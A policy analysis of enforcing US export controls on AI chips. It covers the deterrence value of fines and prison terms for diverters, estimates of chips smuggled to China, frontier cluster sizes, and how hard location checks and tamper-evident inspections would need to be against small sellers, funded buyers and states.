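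A fall in the share price can hurt more than a fine. If shares in a company worth $25 billion fall by 1%, the company loses $250 million in market value, about as much as Applied Materials had to pay. But the shareholders bear that loss, and an employee who earns commission on a suspicious sale may own very little stock. The risk of a fall in the share price is therefore more likely to make a board pay for a better compliance team than to deter the employee.

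The effect of an Entity listing depends on how much lawful trade the company has to lose. Megaspeed's business needed new chips, so its listing could be very damaging. A listing may have less effect on an institution that already buys through middlemen. Northwestern Polytechnical, for example, got its H200s after 25 years on the list. A listing also doesn't switch off chips already delivered, and a front company with no other business can just close.

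BIS can list a company before anyone is convicted. It listed Chengdu GaStone, the Chinese company that Shih ran, in 2014, five years before a jury convicted him. That speed makes the list useful after failed location checks, because the evidence may justify stopping sales to a company long before it would convince a jury.

### One order of 27 servers

Lui's alleged order of 27 H100 servers for about $7.6 million is a convenient size for testing these penalties. The court papers cited in the press don't give the number of chips per server, but if each held eight, the order contained 216 chips. If the diverter makes $10,000 per chip, the gain is $2.16 million.

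Suppose first that no location check exists, so there is no attack to pay for. Diversion then pays as long as the gain is larger than the chance of being caught multiplied by the loss. A firm with $10 million to lose breaks even when

*p* = $2.16 million / $10 million = 21.6%

If the owner cares only about money and thinks the chance of being caught is above roughly 22%, the firm should turn the order down. A shell company with $1 million to lose would profit even if it were certain to be caught. It would make $2.16 million and lose $1 million, assuming it had already moved the profit somewhere a court couldn't reach. The $15.2 million civil maximum doesn't change this, because the company couldn't pay it.

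A location check adds the cost of an attack to the cost of diversion, but not enough to change the result. If an attack costs the illustrative $500 per chip plus a one-time $1 million, the gain from the order drops to $1.052 million. The established firm should now refuse once its chance of being caught reaches 10.5%. The shell company would still come out $52,000 ahead if it were certain to be punished.

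That leaves prison for the shell's owner. People value their freedom very differently, but suppose this owner would give up $1 million to avoid a year in prison. Without a location check, the sums look like this:

| Prison term if caught | Total loss, including the $1 million | Deterred above |
|---|---|---|
| None, because the owner is out of reach | $1 million | Never |
| One year, about the known sentence | $2 million | Never |
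| 63 months, Shih's sentence | $6.25 million | 35% |
| 20 years, the maximum for one violation | $21 million | 10% |

The value of a year is invented, and somebody with young children might put it at $10 million. Even so, the table gives good reason not to use the 20-year maximum as *L* in the break-even formula. An assessor who used it would conclude that a 10% chance of arrest deters shell companies, even though sentences like the one in Los Angeles might not deter this owner at all. For a shell company with an owner abroad, smuggling doesn't look like the "losing proposition" that Nvidia called it in a statement carried by NDTV Profit.

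### The chance of being caught

In the formula, doubling the chance of being caught has the same effect as doubling the loss, but criminologists have fairly consistently found that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity. One likely reason is that a person thinking about next month's shipment gives little weight to the twentieth year of a sentence. Most of this research concerns ordinary crime, and a trader planning a $7.6 million order may calculate more carefully than a burglar. But Zheng seems to have thought he was safe, so a longer sentence probably would not have stopped him.

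The risk of arrest also adds up over repeated shipments, and diverters may not notice because each shipment seems safe on its own. If each of ALX's 21 shipments had a 3% chance of leading to an arrest, the chance over the whole series was about 47% (1 − 0.97²¹).

The number of cases BIS can follow up limits how certain punishment is. Its $450 million request for fiscal 2027 includes 1,077 positions, which Gerut says would double the workforce devoted to export controls, so BIS had around 540 people for this work in mid-2026. Congress had approved an extra $44 million, with provision for export officers in Taiwan and Finland. Avellar and Grunewald also blame outdated technology. For comparison, Dennis counts about $974 million of goods and payments across just four prosecutions, though this total is rough because it mixes delivered servers, attempted exports and wire transfers.

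Investigations are also slow. David Rybicki, a lawyer who defends companies in such cases, told Gerut that most take years. The two shipping companies' payments to Earthmade ended in October 2024, and agents arrested Lui two years later. A chip diverted at the start of the scheme would have done much of its useful work by then.

Geography also limits deterrence, because the United States has no extradition treaty with China and a defendant who stays there is safe from an American prison for as long as Beijing allows it. Chang is still a fugitive, and several people who allegedly supplied money or customers to the other networks remain abroad and unnamed. BIS can fine a foreign company without an arrest, but to enforce the fine it needs assets to collect from or a trading relationship to cut off.

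Foreign governments can fill part of this gap. Singapore and Taiwan have charged 14 people in total, some of whom US agents might never have reached. But foreign cooperation isn't guaranteed. In the Earthmade case, someone allegedly wrote to a Malaysian official that all 27 servers had gone to China, and there is no public sign that Malaysia acted on this.

### Deterred, displaced or out of reach

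Small sellers in the United States should be the easiest to deter. They can't hide behind a large organisation, and if convicted they could lose their home and business as well as their freedom. The ALX partners and the three brokers allegedly went ahead most likely because they underestimated the risk, so visible arrests would probably deter such people more than longer sentences. The student courier in Singapore was mostly beyond the reach of these penalties, and even if fear had stopped him, his employer could have found someone else for $600.

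Penalties tend to displace an organised network. American members have good reason to leave after an arrest, and some will cooperate, but the customers abroad still want chips. The network can change its route, as the Gatekeeper group did after Atlanta, or buy from resellers in Asia instead of American suppliers. Displacement still helps a regulator, since every new route costs money and brings in people who might talk, but the arrests in one case are weak evidence of how many chips the final customer goes without.

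Insiders are probably easier to deter than the networks that recruit them. A sales manager at a server maker has a salary and a career to lose, and usually lives where prosecutors can find him. Liaw's bond was $5 million. But if the allegations against him are true, even a co-founder with that much to lose can decide the risk is acceptable.

US prosecutors largely cannot reach the staff of Chinese AI companies while they stay in China. Tom's Hardware reports that servers in the Super Micro case went to Alibaba, which denies receiving them. US prosecutors have not charged Alibaba. Whether or not the report is accurate, the three men associated with Super Micro face the criminal risk. The threat of losing foreign customers or licensed chips may still deter a company that has them, but it matters less to one that has already lost its lawful supply.

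Such a buyer still pays for penalties indirectly, because sellers will charge more when they take more risk. A 30% chance of losing $10 million is an expected loss of $3 million. Spread over 216 chips, that adds nearly $14,000 to the price of each. A company that needs the chips badly might pay that, but a university with a small grant might not.

Penalties have almost no direct effect on state programmes. A foreign court can't imprison the director of a Chinese military laboratory, and sanctions on the laboratory give it little reason to stop buying. Penalties can affect a state's foreign suppliers and agents and raise the prices it pays, but they may do neither when the seller is a dealer inside China, such as one in Xi'an.

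### How a location check would raise the odds

Several of these investigations relied on tip-offs. A compulsory location check would give investigators a lead whenever a batch of chips did not respond. That lead might come within weeks of the diversion, while bank accounts were still open and the people who signed the papers were still in the country.

Avellar and Grunewald stress that such mechanisms detect violations but don't enforce anything by themselves. They suggest using the timed check first, then sending inspectors or asking for a video inspection when something looks wrong. So the number of alerts that somebody follows up matters as much as the check's accuracy.

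This example uses the 27-server order again, with invented odds. The diverter has a 10% chance of being caught by the old methods. A location check has a 90% chance of flagging the missing chips, investigators follow up half of these alerts, and half of those investigations end with a penalty for somebody within reach of the authorities. The check adds a separate 22.5% chance of punishment, which brings the combined chance to about 30%. That is well above the 21.6% at which the firm with $10 million to lose should refuse the order.

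If investigators can follow up only one alert in ten, the combined chance is about 14%, and the firm goes ahead. The check and its hardware are unchanged, but they no longer deter the firm because BIS is short of staff. An automatic consequence would help. For instance, a rule could require suppliers to stop selling to any company with a batch of unexplained silent chips until it produced them. That would require no arrests and very few investigators, and it would affect companies even in countries that refuse extradition.

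The shell company's owner is harder to deter. For a sentence like Shih's, the table put the threshold at a 35% chance of being caught, so the order is still worth taking at 30%. An owner abroad has no such threshold. For both owners, a regulator has to rely on making sure the next supplier sees the failed check before it accepts an order.

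## Which group location checks must defeat to limit frontier training

Which group a location check should withstand depends on how many chips each group diverts and who ends up with them. A state laboratory may be the strongest attacker, but if it obtains only a few dozen chips, stopping it does little to limit the training of large models.

### How many chips diverters have moved

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), estimates that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. The estimate comes from a simulation that draws random values for each uncertain input and records the spread of results. It covers two routes. In one, shell companies buy small lots from resellers. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies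 as fronts, buy in bulk and pass on part of the stock. CNAS also found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, but it calls these data patchy and likely unreliable.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher figure for a longer period, 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Its median in actual chips is 466,000. An H100-equivalent (H100e) measures a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers relative to an H100, so an A100 counts as about 0.3 and a Blackwell chip as about 2.5. The unit ignores memory and networking. A B300 counts for more under the export-control score, at about 3.4 H100s.

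Epoch AI estimated the size of the trade in two ways. One model starts with alleged diversions, which total about 282,000 H100e, and adjusts for exaggerated allegations and undetected schemes. Its median is about 530,000 H100e. The other multiplies the number of sellers inside China by what each might sell in a year, and its median is about 700,000 H100e. The largest unknown is the share of diversion that has been detected. Epoch AI's central guess is 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, but it allows for anything from 10% to 80%.

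The analysis site ChinaTalk produced a third estimate, of 452,000 H100e. The three estimates are fairly close, but they aren't independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch AI's model of sellers follows the CNAS method.

Trade records are a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The $3.2 billion gap would buy about 91,000 chips at $35,000 each, the price implied by Earthmade's order for 27 servers. Some of these servers may not have held controlled chips, and Malaysia is only one route.

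Counts of chips named in documents are far lower. C4ADS identified 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025, worth $13.4 million, or an average of $268,000 each, roughly the price of one server. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the volume. Epoch AI's interval is the best available range for planning, but its midpoint of 660,000 could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

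### How large a frontier cluster is now

In March 2025 the Colossus data centre in Memphis had about 200,000 chips, then the largest known total at one site. Epoch AI finds that this record has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, updated in August 2026, lists the successor site with about 440,000 Blackwell chips, equivalent to 1.11 million H100s. A later Epoch AI listing gives the successor site 1.475 million H100 equivalents, with the site OpenAI uses in Abilene, Texas, next at 1.019 million.

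A training run may use only part of a site. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* cautions that operators can divide a data centre among many jobs and users.

Chinese developers appear to train on much smaller clusters. The clusters that DePue's study estimated for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3 come to roughly 7,600 and 11,400 H100e, each about 1% of Colossus 2 or less. The largest Chinese site in Epoch AI's table, Alibaba's in Zhangbei, had about 130,000 H100e in January 2026.

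"Frontier training" can therefore mean very different amounts of hardware. If DePue's estimates are right, about 10,000 H100e is enough to train a recent Chinese flagship model. A cluster of 100,000 H100e would be among the largest in China, and matching the biggest American site takes more than a million.

### What the known cases could supply

The table converts the main cases into H100e. Most of the figures rest on allegations.

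| Case | Chips | H100e | Cases of this size needed for 100,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student courier | 6 A100s | 2 | About 53,000 |
| Janford Realtor, delivered | 400 A100s | 126 | About 790 |
| ALX Solutions | About 1,600 | About 1,600 | About 63 |
| Operation Gatekeeper, Hsu's part | 1,776 H100s | 1,776 | About 56 |
| Taiwan servers | 1,040 B300s | About 2,600 | About 38 |
| Earthmade Computer | About 8,500 | Up to 8,500 | About 12 |
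| Super Micro, the $510 million | 8,000 to 16,000 | 14,000 to 29,000 | About 3 to 7 |
| Super Micro, half to all of the $2.5 billion | 40,000 to 80,000 | 70,000 to 141,000 | 1 or 2 |
| Megaspeed | 0 to 50,000 | 0 to 111,000 | 1, if all of them went to China |

The chip counts for Earthmade and Taiwan are the earlier estimates, which assume eight chips per server. Epoch AI's counts for Hsu and ALX are higher than the earlier estimates. It cites Hsu's plea deal for its count of 1,776 H100s that reached China, and its ALX count is more than twice the 670 chips that $20 million would buy.

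The Super Micro case has two rows because the $510 million covers only a few weeks. Prosecutors also allege that Company-1 couldn't store or use everything it bought and that "most" of the servers it ordered for the defendants went to China. Epoch AI therefore assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion was diverted. The lower row uses Epoch AI's conversion of about $31,000 a chip.

Epoch AI is much more cautious about Megaspeed. The company had imported at least 136,000 GPUs by November 2025, and Nvidia found the equivalent of about 86,000 at its sites. The other 50,000 may have gone to China, or they may have been somewhere Nvidia didn't look.

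Small sellers and most organised networks couldn't supply a frontier cluster. Earthmade would have had just enough chips for a training run the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's if they were all H100s and went to one buyer. Only the Super Micro scheme, and possibly Megaspeed, was large enough to fill a cluster of 100,000 H100e. No case comes close to the size of Colossus 2. Epoch AI's median estimate for all diverted compute is only about 60% of that site's August capacity, and those chips are spread among many owners.

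The alleged flow is also concentrated. Super Micro and Megaspeed make up about 89% of the H100e in Epoch AI's list of allegations. If only half of the Super Micro servers were diverted and Megaspeed diverted nothing, Super Micro would still make up 71%. The true share may be lower, because large schemes leave more records for investigators to find. Some sellers in China told reporters about orders of 200 or 300 chips, but their stock may have come from the same large schemes.

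### Three design targets

A regulator could aim for location checks that stop small sellers and networks acting alone, that also withstand a funded buyer, or that withstand a state. The flow shares below are rough because they come from the same list of allegations.

| Design target | Flow removed | Hardening needed | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small sellers and networks | Most of it at first; 10% to 29% if every large scheme later pays for an attack | Signed firmware, a key for each chip, a registry, a deadline for replies, random physical checks | Buyers who can pay for an attack; chips already diverted |
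| Also a funded buyer | Most of the other 71% to 89% | All of the above, plus outside testing for software flaws and physical protection that forces slow work on each chip | New software flaws; rented chips; small numbers for state laboratories |
| A state | Probably a few per cent more | Protection against national laboratories and sabotage of the chip's design | Chips in places where nobody can inspect them |

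The first target is worth meeting quickly, even though a rich buyer could eventually get past it. In the Super Micro case, the replicas at Company-1's storage site could not have answered a timed check. Company-1 bought an average of about $104 million of servers a month over two years. If discovery of the first missing batch had cut off its supply within two months, Company-1 would have received about $208 million of servers, or 8% of the total. In practice, the check might have prevented less diversion than this, because much of the hardware allegedly moved within a few weeks.

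The first target also needs no new chips. CNAS proposes that BIS use its existing licensing process to require proof that a chip is outside China as a condition of importing chips. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* reported on 1 December that the Commerce Department will require licences for advanced-chip shipments to five countries, with an exception for some American-headquartered businesses. If that is right, the CNAS proposal would cover more sales. EconoTimes is a minor outlet, so the report needs confirmation from the department's own text.

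The second target involves a buyer who can spread development costs over thousands of chips, so the work required on each chip is the better obstacle. At the three working days per chip assumed earlier, the buyer would need 480 laboratory machines to finish 40,000 chips in one year. At $2 million each, the machines would cost $960 million, compared with about $1.25 billion for the chips. The buyer could use fewer machines, but many of the chips would sit idle for years while newer models came out.

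This works only if there is no easier attack through software, so testing the firmware should come before expensive physical protection. Petrie points out that the circuits on advanced AI chips are smaller than the most common ion-beam editing tools can resolve. That makes altering a circuit harder, but it doesn't necessarily stop someone from reading out a key.

New hardware takes time to develop and deploy. Ansari cites an estimate that built-in compute meters, a comparable project, would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. AI chips with the protection might spread faster, because the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If that growth continued and every new chip had the protection, after two years older chips would make up only about 16% of all computing power ever sold.

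The third target would remove very little more. The universities in C4ADS's records bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million in about six months. Even if the Chinese government received everything Earthmade allegedly sold, that would be about 1% of Epoch AI's median total. Secret purchases could be larger, but a state would need to hide tens of thousands of chips to change the comparison much.

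Location checks meant to limit frontier training should therefore be designed to defeat the funded buyer. A regulator should still start with the checks that stop small sellers and networks, and then require stronger protection in the next chip generation. It shouldn't wait for a design that could defeat a state.

### Help from a buyer or a state

An AI company can give a smuggling network the engineers it lacks. This is the main reason the first target isn't enough, since nearly all the chips that matter for training go to customers who could afford to help. But even with copied keys, if the chips are in Inner Mongolia and registered in Malaysia, something in Malaysia has to answer with each chip's key. For 5,000 chips, the buyer needs a building there that looks like a data centre, and staff who can explain it to inspectors. A random request to see ten physical chips would probably expose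 the arrangement.

A state could help the buyer. If it handed over a software attack that worked on every chip, the second target would fail until the manufacturer fixed the flaw. If it offered laboratory time, the number of machines would still limit how many chips the buyer could attack. Ten machines would get through about 833 B300s in a year, or 2,100 H100e, which is less than a third of the estimated DeepSeek cluster. Protection that makes every chip slow to attack is therefore useful even when a state is involved.

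### Scattered chips, inference and substitutes

Training no longer requires all the chips to be in one place. Ansari reports that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. The largest current models are far bigger, and slow links between sites waste computing time, so this isn't yet an easy way to reach the frontier. Scattering the chips would help a buyer hide them from satellites and inspectors, but each chip would still have to pass a timed check wherever it is.

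Exemptions for small owners are dangerous. If owners with fewer than 50 chips didn't have to report, a buyer could collect 3,000 Blackwells from 62 of them without triggering an alert.

Small lots also matter because diverted chips can run finished models. One eight-chip server can do useful inference without being connected to a larger cluster. Suppose a developer has 20,000 lawful chips and uses half of them to serve customers. If it gets 10,000 diverted chips in small lots and serves customers on those instead, it can train on all 20,000 lawful chips without adding any diverted ones to its training cluster. CNAS estimates that smuggled chips made up between 1% and 40% of the training capacity China acquired in 2024, and between 1% and 30% of its inference capacity. Regulators should therefore judge a location check by the total computing power it removes, not just by the large clusters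 it prevents.

Lawful substitutes can replace some of the computing power lost to location checks, but domestic chips can't yet replace most of it. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's large data centre in Inner Mongolia has Huawei Ascend chips equivalent to 81,000 H100s, about 7% of Colossus 2's August capacity. It projects that the centre will reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028. Epoch AI also expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

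Licensed imports could supply much more computing power. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make itself until at least 2028. Known sales were far below three million before Nvidia stopped shipping. Chips rented abroad would pass a location check, but their contribution is harder to assess. Fortune (2025) relays a report that Chinese engineers carried hard drives of data to Malaysia to build models on Nvidia chips there.

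Epoch AI's median estimate implies that diverted chips provide roughly a third of China's computing power. If a location check eventually cut that supply in half, and substitutes replaced half of the loss, China's total computing power would fall by about 8%. The resulting delay would help China's competitors, but it wouldn't stop frontier training in China. The effect would be larger if the US also restricted licensed sales and rentals.

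### Tamper evidence as a standard for states

Ansari argues that governments should hold AI hardware to a standard of tamper evidence, as in the safeguards run by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), rather than expect it to be tamper-proof against states. The IAEA can't physically stop a country from moving uranium, but it keeps accounts of declared material, sends inspectors, watches sites remotely and takes environmental samples. Diverting material therefore carries a serious risk of discovery, which may deter a government from trying.

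The argument for chips is similar. A state with good laboratories can probably break any one chip, so a promise to prevent every attack isn't credible. Making attacks leave evidence is more achievable, and a state that wants to keep buying chips could lose access to them if inspectors find that evidence.

Accounting would be the easiest part to copy. The gap in Megaspeed's stock was found by counting, without special hardware. Inspectors could also examine a sample of chips for marks of physical attack. If somebody has opened 1% of the chips in a fleet of 10,000, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Cutting open all 300 would cost $10.5 million in chips alone, at $35,000 each, so inspectors would need a cheaper test first. Ansari also cites researchers who think the most demanding audits, which involve short-notice visits and destructive tests,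 are not yet feasible.

The main weakness is that no agreement gives inspectors access to AI chips, whereas governments have agreed to let IAEA inspectors into nuclear sites. A diverted chip in a Chinese military laboratory may have needle marks from tampering, but no inspector will see them. Satellites can help find large sites, and Epoch AI relied partly on images of cooling towers to estimate the capacity of Horinger. But satellite images can't show serial numbers, and a hall full of diverted Blackwells might look much like one full of Ascends.

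Inspectors can't enter the laboratory in China, but they may be able to visit the declared site in Malaysia, switch on the servers and count them. That visit would probably be more useful for detecting diversion than a seal on the chip. It wouldn't recover the chips, and it would depend on the Malaysian government's cooperation.

Tamper evidence on the chip itself would be most useful for chips that are lawfully in China, such as the licensed H200s. The United States could make inspections a condition of future licences. China might refuse, as its objections to tracking suggest, and the United States could then stop the sales. Losing those sales would hurt companies that want tens of thousands of chips, but not a laboratory that needs 50 and can buy them from a local dealer.
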